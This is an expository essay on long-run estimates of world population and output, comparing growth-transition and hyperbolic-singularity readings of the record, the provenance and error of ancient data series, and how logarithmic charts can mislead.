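# Growth transitions and singularity claims in the long-run record of population and output

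## What is the difference between a growth transition and a singularity?

Scholars have estimated the size of the human population and the world economy back to about 10,000 BCE, and a few have extended their estimates back a million years or more. The early figures are rough, but there is little doubt that growth was extremely slow for most of that time and is fast now. Scholars disagree about how it sped up. It may have jumped a few times from one steady rate to a higher one, and each such jump is called a growth transition. The usual candidates are the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Or growth may have been speeding up all along, in a pattern that reaches infinity on a definite date if extended on paper. That date is called a singularity.

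A growth rate is the proportional change in a quantity per year. A village of 1,000 people that gains 20 in a year grows at 2 per cent. Its doubling time is about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, or 35 years. If the rate stays at 2 per cent, every doubling takes about 35 years. Growth at a constant rate is called exponential. In everyday speech the word often means fast, but a population that grows by 0.001 per cent a year, and takes about 70,000 years to double, also grows exponentially.

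The usual measure of the world economy is gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services produced in a year. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates that GWP was 1.6 billion dollars in 10,000 BCE and 74 trillion dollars in 2019, twice the figure for 2000. (These are 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.) GWP therefore doubled about fifteen and a half times in 12,000 years. If the doublings had been evenly spaced, each would have taken nearly 800 years, but the last took 19. Growth whose rate rises in this way is called superexponential.

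The 1.6 billion is four million people times 400 dollars a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. This shortcut makes sense only in a Malthusian economy, where extra output leads to more people and leaves income per person near subsistence. If a better plough raises the harvest by a tenth, everyone eats better for a while and more children survive, until the population is also a tenth larger and each person is back to the old ration. According to Roodman, most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800. Before then, output mostly tracked population, so estimates of one can stand in for estimates of the other.

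### The growth equation

One short equation covers both steady and accelerating growth. Let *y* be the size of whatever is growing, people or dollars. Then

$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{B}$$

The left side is the growth rate. The positive constant *s* sets the general pace, and *B*, the scale effect, determines how strongly the growth rate rises with size. If *B* is 0, the growth rate stays at *s*, and growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so an economy ten times as large grows ten times as fast. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) estimates *B* at 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE. At that value, an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast.

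If *B* is above 0, a larger population grows faster because its members interact. Roodman traces the reasoning to a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. If two islands have equal populations and no contact, and each grows at 1 per cent a year, their combined population also grows at 1 per cent. If *B* is 0, that rate stays the same after boats connect the islands. If *B* is 1, the islanders now form a single population of twice the size, which grows at 2 per cent. People copy one another's inventions, for instance, and have more to copy when more of them are in touch. They can also get in one another's way, and if that effect is stronger, *B* is negative and growth slows as the population gets larger.

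The equation has an exact solution, and the way to it makes plain where the infinity comes from. The trick is to follow *y* to the power −*B* instead of *y*. (When *B* is 1, this is the reciprocal, 1/*y*.) It shrinks as *y* grows, and its rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,y^{-B} = -B\,y^{-B-1}\,\frac{dy}{dt} = -sB$$

The *y*'s have cancelled. However large the economy is, this quantity drops by the same amount, *sB*, every year. It moves down a straight line, and a straight line that keeps going down hits zero. Starting from a size *y*₀ at time 0, the solution and the date of the singularity are

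$$y = \left(y_0^{-B} - sBt\right)^{-1/B}, \qquad t_c = \frac{y_0^{-B}}{sB}$$

At the date *t*c the bracket is zero and *y* is infinite. Any value of *B* above 0, however small, makes the line slope downwards and reach zero at a finite date, and a smaller value only makes that date later. If *B* is exactly 0, the line is flat and never reaches zero. The solution is then the ordinary exponential, *y*₀ times *e* to the power *st*, which grows without limit but is finite at every date.

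The present growth rate is *s* times *y*₀ to the power *B*, so the time left before the singularity is 1 divided by the product of *B* and that rate. If *B* is 1, an economy growing at 1 per cent a year has 100 years left. Its next doubling takes 50 years, after which it grows at 2 per cent, and the doubling after that takes 25. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so infinitely many fit into the century (50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on adds up to 100). If *B* is 0.55, the economy has 182 years left, and each doubling takes about 32 per cent of the remaining time (in general, the fraction is 1 minus 2 to the power −*B*).

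| Years needed, starting from growth of 1 per cent a year | *B* = 0 | *B* = 0.55 | *B* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 69 | 58 | 50 |
| Second doubling | 69 | 39 | 25 |
| Third doubling | 69 | 27 | 12.5 |
| Fourth doubling | 69 | 18 | 6.3 |
| First ten doublings together | 693 | 178 | 99.9 |
| All doublings together | no limit | 182 | 100 |

The columns start fairly close together. Errors in a mediocre population estimate could obscure the difference between a first doubling in 58 years and one in 69. The three cases become unmistakably different only after several doublings.

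### Acceleration without a singularity

A growth rate can rise without limit while both the rate and the size of the economy remain finite at every date. Suppose the rate starts at 1 per cent and itself grows by 1 per cent a year. It reaches 2.7 per cent after a century and nearly 150 per cent after five centuries. This is double-exponential growth. Here each doubling of the economy adds 0.7 of a percentage point to the growth rate, whereas with *B* at 1 each doubling of the economy doubles the growth rate. Roodman points out that the demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology has double-exponential solutions, which accelerate but never become infinite at a finite date.

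Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, define a "Type I" growth explosion as one in which growth rates rise without bound but stay finite, and a "Type II" explosion as one in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, also describe a much milder possibility, a permanent but one-off increase in the growth rate. Their example is the Industrial Revolution, which raised global growth from near zero to over 2 per cent a year.

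That one-off increase is the growth transition. In the equation, *B* is 0 before and after, and *s* rises. An economy that used to double every 700 years comes to double every 35, and then stays at that rate. The long period of roughly constant growth on either side is a growth mode, and the transition counts as discrete if it is short compared with the modes it separates. Unlike a positive scale effect, a past transition of this kind does not imply any further acceleration, though another jump is possible.

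An endless series of growth transitions could still produce a singularity. If each transition led to a much faster mode and came after a shorter wait, the waits could add up to a finite time, just as the doubling times do in the table. Roodman makes this point about the economist Robin Hanson's growth modes. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson grants that it would be quite unreasonable to expect an infinite series of ever-faster modes, and asks only whether there might be one more.

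The word "hyperbolic" has caused confusion. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tests what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy (*B* = 1). In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that the important question is whether *B* is above 0, because a value of 0.3 or 0.5 also gives a singularity, only a later one. The objection seems right for the question in Garfinkel's title, because evidence against *B* = 1 may not rule out *B* = 0.4. Below, "hyperbolic" refers to any *B* above 0, and strict proportionality is written as *B* = 1.

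### The technological singularity

"Singularity" has a second meaning in writing about machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) used it for the creation of intelligence greater than human, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected this between 2005 and 2030. He reasoned that people cannot foresee what minds better than their own will do, so they cannot foresee the future beyond that point. Growth may well be very fast after it, but a singularity in this sense does not require any quantity to become infinite.

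"Singularity" has since acquired more meanings. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine, including accelerating change, self-improving technology and a prediction horizon, beyond which forecasts fail. Only one of the nine involves infinite progress in finite time, and Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes the core sense to be an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a better one, whether or not any quantity diverges. Aghion and his co-authors think Vinge appears to be predicting a Type II explosion, while Sandberg lists him under the prediction horizon. Sandberg's label fits Vinge's own definition better, since that definition depends on superhuman intelligence and contains no infinite quantity.

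Neither kind of singularity requires the other. Machines could make the future unforeseeable while output grew at 10 per cent a year, and von Foerster's team found a singularity in population figures without referring to computers. Sandberg complains that people conflate the two and then dismiss the technological singularity as unphysical because infinities are unphysical. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and treat a hyperbolic curve fitted to old population figures as evidence about thinking machines. Below, "singularity" without an adjective means the mathematical kind.

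### What an infinite result means

*t*c is not a credible forecast, because the equation ignores the time that pregnancies, harvests and building take. Leaving these delays out matters little when growth is 1 per cent a year, but near the singularity they are what limits growth. With *B* at 1, a population half a year before its singularity would have to double in three months, which is less time than a pregnancy takes. Roodman makes a similar point about inventions. The calculus treats innovation as infinitely many tiny steps that reach the whole globe at once, but real inventions take time to spread, and any delay makes the result very large instead of infinite. Von Foerster's team put infinite population at Friday, 13 November 2026, and Roodman takes the choice of day as a sign that they were joking.

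Sandberg argues that the infinity need not discredit the equation for earlier centuries, because there is no reason to demand that so abstract a model hold for all time. It may describe growth accurately for a long stretch and then leave the range where it applies. Some growth theorists have thought otherwise, and Sandberg describes work that accepts a model of knowledge only if knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date and never starts from zero at a finite date in the past. In the equation above, those two conditions rule out every value of *B* except exactly 0, which leaves only exponential growth before any data are examined. Exponential growth cannot continue forever either, because even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains room only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually exceeds.

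Sandberg's answer is better, but on his reading the singularity date means only that the pattern must break before then. Growth could become far faster than today and then hit a limit, it could collapse, or the acceleration could fade long before anything dramatic happened. Population took the last course. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and, by Roodman's account, had halved by 2020.

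### Three readings of the record

There are three readings to test. The first is continuous acceleration, in which a single positive *B* has applied for thousands of years, and farming and industry are small deviations from one long curve. The second is separate growth modes, in which the growth rate was roughly constant within each era and changed in about two discrete transitions. The third is the irregular reading, in which premodern growth followed no simple law, or the figures are too poor to reveal one. Garfinkel leans toward the third. He thinks the most likely alternative to hyperbolic growth is that each earlier era was a "hard-to-characterize mess" under a rough ceiling on growth rates, and he describes the state of knowledge as one of significant ignorance. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* also allows for a mixture, with gradual acceleration in some periods and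 distinct modes in others.

On all three readings, growth is much faster now than in antiquity, so that fact cannot decide between them. To distinguish them, we need to know how the growth rate changed within each era. Suppose the world economy grew tenfold between the spread of farming and the eve of industry. With *B* at 0.55, the growth rate should have been about three and a half times as high at the end of that period as at the beginning. If farming was a single growth mode, the rate should have been about the same at both ends, apart from the effects of plagues, wars and good centuries. This difference is hard to detect because measuring a change in the growth rate requires population figures for several ancient dates that are accurate enough to subtract from one another.

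## How are ancient population and output estimated?

A few ancient states counted their people. Chinese officials were keeping population registers for tax purposes more than 2,000 years ago, and fragments of censuses survive from Roman Egypt. Most of the world left no such records, so every ancient world total is a reconstruction. Newberry (2023) surveyed the main datasets in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* and concluded that nearly all of them come from educated guesswork. At best, researchers estimate each region's population from old censuses and from the number of people that a given kind of farming could feed, then add up the regions. At worst, Newberry writes, they fudge figures to match a historical story.

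More direct methods exist in principle. Geneticists can estimate when the mutations in today's gene pool arose, and a period that contributed few of them may have had few people. Archaeologists can count dated remains, on the assumption that more people leave more bones, tools and pots. Newberry thinks neither method can yet produce a world total covering many millennia. The genetic method is still too crude, and the archaeological record is too patchy, partly because old deposits disappear.

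### Population since the start of farming

Most later figures go back to a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. They joked that on rare occasions they just "pulled figures out of the sky", and for the time before 10,000 BCE they reasoned partly from the density of living gorillas. Even so, Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, called their estimates the most detailed and best documented.

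Later authors mostly borrowed their figures from earlier work. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) used McEvedy and Jones's numbers for 10,000 BCE onwards, and De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) used Kremer's. Maddison used McEvedy and Jones for Africa and to fill gaps elsewhere. The demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci copied his early figures from Jean-Noël Biraben, who had drawn a curve through published national figures and "extended it into the past". McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on work from 1948. Newberry tried to trace the United Nations' figures for the centuries before 1950 and was led to other UN publications that did not contain them.

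The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which Dutch researchers built for studying land use and climate, belongs to the same family. For version 3.2, Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, took most of their pre-1950 population figures from McEvedy and Jones, Livi-Bacci and Maddison. Version 3.5 came out in June 2025. Klein Goldewijk (2025), in *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*, lists its major updates, which are mostly better dates for the arrival of farming and better land-use maps, and include no new source of ancient population counts.

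The similarity of the published series is therefore unsurprising. According to Roodman, they rarely differ by more than 30 per cent where they overlap. That agreement would be impressive if the series had been produced independently. De Long, who plotted eight of them together, rightly concluded that their closeness shows "just that they are the same", not that they are correct.

Some of the figures also have an assumed growth rate built into them. The demographer John Durand graded the economist Colin Clark's world estimates from A to D. He gave most of them a D, which meant that Clark had assumed a rate of population growth without specific evidence about the place and time. Measuring growth from such figures only recovers Clark's assumption. Interpolation causes the same problem. If a compiler has totals for 1 CE and 1000 CE and fills in the centuries between them at a constant rate, a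 statistical test will find constant growth. Roodman avoids HYDE for this reason. Its evenly spaced figures are useful to climate modellers, but here the interpolated quantity is the one under study. Newberry slightly prefers HYDE because its recent figures are better, but those figures help little with antiquity.

Newberry also calls HYDE essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones, but this is wrong for the early dates. Kremer's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 5 million in 5000 BCE and 170 million in 1 CE, while HYDE 3.2 has 4.4 million, 19 million and 232 million. In Kremer's figures, annual growth rises about sixteenfold, from 0.0045 per cent between 10,000 and 5000 BCE to 0.071 per cent between 5000 BCE and 1 CE. In HYDE's, it less than doubles, from 0.029 to 0.050 per cent. Most of this difference comes from the disputed estimate for 5000 BCE.

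There is some reason to think the older numbers are too low. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues say this about their own sources for some regions and periods. *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use* (2019), which drew on more than 250 archaeologists, found that people had transformed much of the planet by 3,000 years ago, considerably earlier than in the usual reconstructions. This could mean that there were more people than estimated or that each person used more land.

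### What the errors do to a growth rate

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues allow for an error in their estimates of roughly 100 per cent either way in 10,000 BCE, 75 per cent in 1 CE, 25 per cent in 1700 and 1 per cent in 2000. These ranges are based partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on the team's own judgement, and Roodman points out that the team attaches no probabilities to them.

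An average growth rate depends on two population figures, *P*₁ and *P*₂, and the number of years *T* between them:

$$g = \frac{\ln P_2 - \ln P_1}{T}$$

If one of the figures is wrong by a factor *f*, the growth rate is wrong by ln *f* divided by the length of the interval, *T*, so the error is smaller over longer intervals. Doubling one of the figures shifts the rate by 0.007 percentage points a year over ten thousand years, but by 0.07 points over one thousand. Errors this small still matter because ancient growth rates were also tiny. The table below combines HYDE's lowest starting figure with its highest final figure, and its highest starting figure with its lowest final figure.

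| Growth in per cent a year | Best estimate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.040 | 0.019 | above 0.106 |
| 1 to 1000 CE | 0.033 | −0.084 | 0.228 |
| 1000 to 1700 | 0.087 | −0.035 | 0.205 |
| 1700 to 1900 | 0.510 | 0.373 | 0.679 |

HYDE's population ranges clearly show faster growth after 1700 than before, but the ranges for the first millennium are too wide to show whether population grew at all in that period.

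These are worst cases, because an author who overestimates China in one century will probably overestimate it in the next, and errors in the same direction largely cancel when one figure is subtracted from the other. But a test for acceleration needs at least three dates, and an error at the middle date distorts growth in both periods, in opposite directions. Suppose population grew steadily for two thousand years and the estimate for the halfway point is 30 per cent too high. Measured growth is then 0.026 percentage points a year too high in the first millennium and 0.026 too low in the second. The gap between the two is larger than HYDE's whole growth rate for the years 1 to 1000, so steady growth looks like a marked slowdown. If the middle estimate is too low, steady growth looks like an acceleration.

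Klein Goldewijk and colleagues answer that their data are acceptable for mapping old farmland because the implied growth rates seem plausible. That is probably fair, but the same check can't justify using the data to test theories of growth, because judging which rates are plausible already requires a view of how populations grew. Roodman tries to allow for the errors by giving the most ancient observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. His rough justification assumes that errors at neighbouring dates are independent, and there is little reason to be confident of that when the figures have been borrowed from one source to the next.

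### Before farming

For populations before 10,000 BCE, many authors still rely on three estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. He multiplied population density by inhabited area. For 300,000 BCE, he used 0.012 people per square kilometre and 85 million square kilometres, which gives about 1 million people.

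Hanson dismissed these numbers as "forty year old speculations from a single source" and replaced them with two newer ones. He took a population of about ten thousand in 2 million BCE from genetic work by the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues. The second figure, half a million, came from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, and Hanson dated it to 750,000 BCE.

Roodman doubts that either is an improvement. The genetic evidence concerns a bottleneck, when the ancestors of everyone now alive were few. It gives the size of that breeding population, but not how many other people were alive whose lines later died out. For his estimate, Weiss multiplied density by area, as Deevey had done, using 0.28 people per square kilometre and 34.5 million square kilometres. The product is 9.65 million, about nineteen times the half million in his paper. Roodman calls this an apparent order-of-magnitude error,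 and Weiss quickly assumed there was a mistake when Roodman wrote to him.

It is unclear where the mistake lies. If the density and the area are right, there were more than twice as many people in the middle of the Ice Age as on the eve of farming, which is hard to believe. If the half million is right, the density should have been about 0.014, close to Deevey's figure, so the density may be the mistake. Roodman keeps Deevey's numbers because nobody has obviously improved on them.

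The choice between Deevey's numbers and Hanson's replacements affects the dispute over the shape of growth. If Deevey's numbers lead up to 4 million in 10,000 BCE, the doubling time falls from about 230,000 years to 160,000 and then to 58,000, so growth was already accelerating among hunter-gatherers. With Hanson's replacements, the doubling time is about 220,000 years before 750,000 BCE and 250,000 years after, which is close to a steady rate. Neither pattern is strong evidence. Deevey's last doubling time depends on the difference between 3.34 million and 4 million, which are guesses by different authors.

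### Maddison's output figures

Maddison estimated world output for benchmark years: 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870, 1913 and more recent dates. He took the level of each country's output in 1990 and worked backwards using estimates of growth. From 1820 on, he could often use national accounts that economic historians had reconstructed. He wrote that the documentation for earlier years is weaker and "the element of conjecture bigger".

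Maddison conjectured that income per person in China was $450 in both 1 and 1000 CE, and $600 in 1300, 1400, 1500 and 1820. Actual incomes would have fluctuated, so these figures are judgements about a general level. He supported them with indirect evidence such as the share of people living in towns, since a rising share suggests that farmers are producing more than they need to survive. In the year 1000, Europe had four towns with more than 10,000 inhabitants. By 1800, such towns held 10.6 per cent of Western Europeans and 3.8 per cent of the Chinese.

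Other historians interpret the evidence differently. Maddison put Western European income at twice the Chinese level by 1820, but Kenneth Pomeranz thinks average incomes in China and Japan were probably at least comparable with Western Europe's even in the late eighteenth century. China had about 381 million people in 1820, over a third of humanity. Such disagreement about so large an economy two centuries ago makes it hard to treat the figures for the year 1 as firm.

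In *The World Economy*, Maddison explains that he had originally included a rough world series back to 1500 mainly to emphasise how dramatically growth accelerated afterwards. Such figures may be too rough to show when growth accelerated.

The Maddison Project has continued Maddison's work since his death. Its latest release, *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2023), covers 169 countries up to 2022. It includes income series for 13 countries that begin centuries before the Industrial Revolution (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, *The Maddison Project*, 2024). Some of the work behind such series is close to direct measurement. For France, for example, Roodman uses estimates from 1280 onwards that draw on wages and prices in old accounts, including those for work on Chartres Cathedral.

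Better evidence for a few countries has not led to a new ancient world total. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, last updated in July 2026, still applies the growth rates from Maddison's 2010 database to every year before 1820. According to the economic historian Emanuele Felice in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, Bolt and van Zanden have sorted Maddison's numbers into four grades, from official statistics at the top to "guess estimates" at the bottom.

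### De Long's million years

De Long wanted an income series that went back a million years, but he had Maddison's world income figures only from 1820. He noticed that from then until about the Second World War, population grew faster when income was higher. Each extra percentage point of growth was associated with an extra $1,165 of income per person. De Long interpreted this in Malthusian terms, with population growth indicating how far above subsistence people lived. He then applied the relationship to Kremer's population figures to estimate earlier incomes.

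De Long's results imply an income of about $340 when population is not growing. In Kremer's estimates, population was growing by about 0.055 per cent a year around 1 CE, averaged over neighbouring intervals. That growth adds $64, giving an estimated income of $404. Around 1000 CE, population was growing by 0.133 per cent a year, which adds $154 to the $340 and gives $494.

The Maddison figures that Roodman uses move the other way in that millennium, as the table shows. De Long published three versions of his own.

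| World income per person, 1990 dollars | 1 CE | 1000 CE | 1500 CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison | 467 | 453 | 566 |
| De Long, without new goods | 404 | 494 | 512 |
| De Long, preferred | 109 | 133 | 138 |
| De Long, constant before 1500 | 115 | 115 | 115 |

The dollar gaps are small compared with modern incomes, but they change the estimates of past growth. With Kremer's population and Maddison's incomes, world output grew more than three times as fast between 1000 and 1500 as in the thousand years before. With De Long's second row, it grew only about one and a half times as fast.

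Roodman objects that De Long took his slope of $1,165 from a period when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions, then applied it to an earlier period when those conditions prevailed. This seems a serious flaw, because the slope may have been different then. Roodman adds that De Long's method poorly predicted the figures Maddison later published for earlier years. This objection is weaker, because Maddison's figures are also largely conjecture.

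De Long's preferred series is so much lower because it adjusts for new goods. Standard accounts value past output at recent prices and ignore that many of today's goods could not be bought then at any price. De Long writes that he would be extremely unhappy with his present income if he could spend it only on the kinds of goods made before 1800. In some models of growth, real output is proportional to purchasing power times the number of kinds of goods. De Long estimated that three-quarters of world spending now goes to goods that did not exist in 1800, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied growth in income per person since 1800 by four.

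De Long's preferred series includes a fourfold gain from new goods, all of it after 1800, which adds 0.7 percentage points a year to growth over two centuries. Roodman points out that new goods also appeared before 1800, and in many places quality and variety improved between 800 and 1800. De Long's timing therefore gives his series a sharper break at the Industrial Revolution than the underlying data have. Hanson fitted his growth modes to this series, while Roodman leaves the adjustment out.

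### How much of premodern output is just population?

Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, Kremer's population rises from 4 million to 425 million, and income per person in Roodman's series rises from $400 to $566. Output therefore doubles a little more than seven times. Population growth accounts for 6.7 of those doublings and income growth for 0.5.

The estimates of income per person also depend on the population estimates. For dates between Maddison's early benchmarks, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell in step with population. His estimate of world income per person therefore falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, as plague reduced the population, although historians think that European incomes rose after the Black Death. De Long calculates income directly from population growth. If Kremer's figures overstate population growth at some point, De Long's income estimate is too high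 as well, and the error enters output through both population and income.

In Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), a reprint with added remarks, De Long cheerfully writes that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air" by inferring near-subsistence incomes from slow population growth. A review in The New York Review of Books criticized the economist Gregory Clark's graph of incomes back to 1000 BCE as "largely made up".

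De Long offers one check that does not depend on population figures. Skeletons show that men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches, compared with 69 inches for men today and for earlier hunter-gatherers. Heights show no consistent trend between the invention of farming and the arrival of industry. These findings support the assumption that incomes were low and roughly flat in that period. The drop in height from hunter-gatherers to farmers also suggests that people became poorer when they took up farming, and neither De Long's series nor Roodman's includes such a fall.

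Before 1500, the output series vary mostly with population, so a curve that fits population will usually fit output too, and the second fit adds very little evidence.

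## What do logarithmic plots of history show, and what do they hide?

On a linear chart of GWP a metre tall, with 2019 at the top, the point for 1820 is one centimetre above the bottom, and nearly 12,000 years of earlier history fit inside that centimetre. The curve looks flat and then almost vertical. This shape is little help in working out how growth sped up, because steady growth produces it too. *J curve*, a university teaching page, starts with 10,000 people and lets them grow by 0.22 per cent a year for 6,000 years. After 4,000 years the population is still only about 1 per cent of its final 5.4 billion, so the curve looks flat for most of the period and then rises steeply, even though the growth rate never changes.

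### Size on a logarithmic scale

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion are evenly spaced. If the vertical axis is logarithmic and the time axis is ordinary, the slope of the curve at any date shows the growth rate. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, while hyperbolic growth appears as a curve that keeps getting steeper and becomes vertical at its singularity. A series of growth modes appears as connected straight segments, each steeper than the last, with a bend at every transition.

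Roodman draws the best-fitting straight line through gross world product since 10,000 BCE on a logarithmic plot to show how badly it fits. The poor fit rules out a single exponential for the whole period, which nobody in this dispute defends. The chart is much less useful for distinguishing a smooth curve from a series of straight segments. The years since 1750 take up only about 2 per cent of its width, too little for a gradual bend to look different from a sharp corner.

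### Counting down to a date

The usual remedy is to make the time axis logarithmic as well. The author picks a date in the future and measures how many years before it each observation falls, so that 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before the date are evenly spaced. The solution of the growth equation shows why this is attractive. In terms of the years left before the singularity, it becomes

$$\ln y = -\frac{1}{B}\ln(t_c - t) - \frac{1}{B}\ln(sB)$$

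Hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line if the chosen date is the singularity date *t*c. When *B* is 0.55, output rises about 66-fold each time the number of years left before *t*c falls by a factor of ten.

The steepness of a curve on this chart is the growth rate multiplied by the number of years left before the chosen date, which makes it easy to misread. A population growing at 0.05 per cent a year, 2,000 years before the date, has a steepness of 1. So does an economy growing at 1 per cent a year with 100 years to go, although it is growing twenty times as fast.

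Exponential growth looks stranger still. An economy that doubles every 900 years, roughly Hanson's estimate for the farming era, doubles ten times between 10,000 and 1,000 years before the chosen date. It doubles only once in the next stretch of the axis, from 1,000 years to 100, which is just as wide. In the stretch after that, from 100 years to 10, it grows by 7 per cent. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, even though the growth rate is constant.

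Whoever draws the plot has to choose the date, because the data do not supply it. Hanson used 2050 and called it "somewhat arbitrary". Roodman's technical paper also uses 2050, but his plainer account uses 2047, the median singularity date in the model he fitted to the same figures. Roodman suspects that von Foerster's team chose 2026 informally and then fitted a straight line with that date fixed.

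The choice of reference date greatly changes how much of the logarithmic time axis recent history occupies. For a record that runs from 10,000 BCE to 2020, the time left before 2050 shrinks from about 12,050 years to 30, a factor of 402. Between 1750 and 2020 it shrinks from 300 years to 30, a factor of 10. The years since 1750 therefore take up log 10 divided by log 402, or 38 per cent, of the axis. If the reference date is 2500, the two factors are about 26 and 1.56, and the share is 14 per cent.

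| Reference date | Width taken up by the years since 1750 | Width taken up by the years since 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary time axis) | 2% | 0.6% |
| 2500 | 14% | 4% |
| 2100 | 29% | 13% |
| 2050 | 38% | 20% |
| 2030 | 47% | 29% |

Choosing a near date also makes history appear to approach that date. Equal steps along the time axis go from 10 years before the date to 1 year, a tenth of a year and so on, so the axis never reaches the date and cannot show any later year. If a straight line is still rising where the data stop, extending it can only take it to infinity at the chosen date.

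Whether the points form a straight line depends on the reference date. If growth had followed an exact hyperbola with its singularity in 2047, using 2500 as the reference date would make the curve turn sharply upwards near the end, and in 2019 it would be about 17 times as steep as the straight line. Using 2030 would make the curve flatten instead. Choosing the date that best straightens the points is a reasonable way to estimate when a singularity would fall. But the straightness of the points and their approach to infinity in 2047 are then a single finding, because the date was chosen to make the points straight.

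### Deevey's waves and Roodman's ripples

Deevey published the best-known chart of this kind in *Scientific American* in 1960. It shows his rough population estimates for the past million years on two logarithmic axes, with three successive rises for toolmaking, farming and industry. Deevey expected each rise to end in an equilibrium, according to Nielsen's *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017). A later author whom Hanson quotes described the pattern as "exponential growth followed by a period of approximate stability".

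Hanson objects that the periods of stability may not exist. He is right that steady exponential growth looks like a surge and a plateau on these axes, as the 900-year example shows, so people who drew such waves may have been drawing plain exponentials without realising it. That makes Deevey's picture compatible with separate growth modes, but it is hardly evidence for them, because there are so few estimates from before farming that the shape of the early waves depends more on how they were drawn than on the data.

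Roodman sees mainly the straight line in the same kind of chart. GWP since 10,000 BCE follows it so well that the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations". We can estimate the size of these undulations from the values he gives for the line's future, $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Extended backwards at the same slope, the line passes through about $1.9 trillion in 1820, compared with $741 billion in his data for that year.

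The line is too high by a factor of two and a half at one of the most interesting moments in the record. An economy growing at 1 per cent a year would need more than 90 years to close that gap, but on a chart that runs from $1.6 billion to $500 trillion, the gap takes up about 7 per cent of the height. This is a good fit for a quantity that has grown 46,000-fold. The line describes the long trend, but it is a poor basis for judging by eye whether industrialization was a break from the past.

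### Growth rate against size

A third display leaves dates out altogether. Taking logarithms of both sides of the growth equation gives

$$\ln(\text{growth rate}) = \ln s + B\ln y$$

On a plot of growth rate against size, with both axes logarithmic, exponential growth is a horizontal line and hyperbolic growth is a straight line with upward slope *B*. Separate growth modes form a staircase. Hanson also plotted his data this way, and noted that the result looks noisier but avoids an arbitrary reference date. He saw a rough staircase, and thought each step up could mark a faster way of growing that was impossible until the economy had reached a certain size.

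The noise in a growth-rate plot comes from the data and is harder to see in other displays. If an estimate of output is 30 per cent too high, its point on a logarithmic chart of GWP moves up by about 2 per cent of the chart's height. But if output grew steadily at 0.033 per cent a year for two thousand years, the same error at the midpoint would make the growth rate appear to fall more than eightfold from the first thousand years to the second.

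This display's logarithmic axis cannot show zero or negative growth, so a century of plague is missing from the chart. Errors in size also distort the growth rate. An estimate that is too low makes the economy appear smaller and its next spell of growth appear faster, which can mask a real scale effect. Even so, this seems the least misleading of the three displays, because readers can see when the record is weak.

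### Kurzweil's milestones

Some famous charts of acceleration contain no population or output figures. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted turning points in the history of the universe, life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each one happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. One version uses 27 milestones compiled by the forecaster Theodore Modis, from the first stars 10 billion years ago to the internet and the human genome, dated to 1995.

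Much of that straight line results from arithmetic. The wait between one milestone and the next is part of the time from the first milestone to the present, so it can never be longer than that time. If each date in a list is half as long ago as the one before, the wait is always exactly half the milestone's age, and the line is perfectly straight whatever the events were. Modis's list is close to this pattern, covering about nine powers of ten with roughly three milestones in each.

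A compiler who picks a few memorable events from the past century, a few from the past millennium and a few from the past million years will produce a list in which events become more frequent toward the present, even without intending to. If 27 turning points were evenly spaced, they would be about 370 million years apart and human history would probably contain none, and a list like that seems unlikely to be published.

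Recent events are also better recorded and seem more important, and the compiler has to decide which of them to group. Modis explains in an appendix that his dates generally represent averages of clustered events. One of his milestones is the first orangutan, and another combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik.

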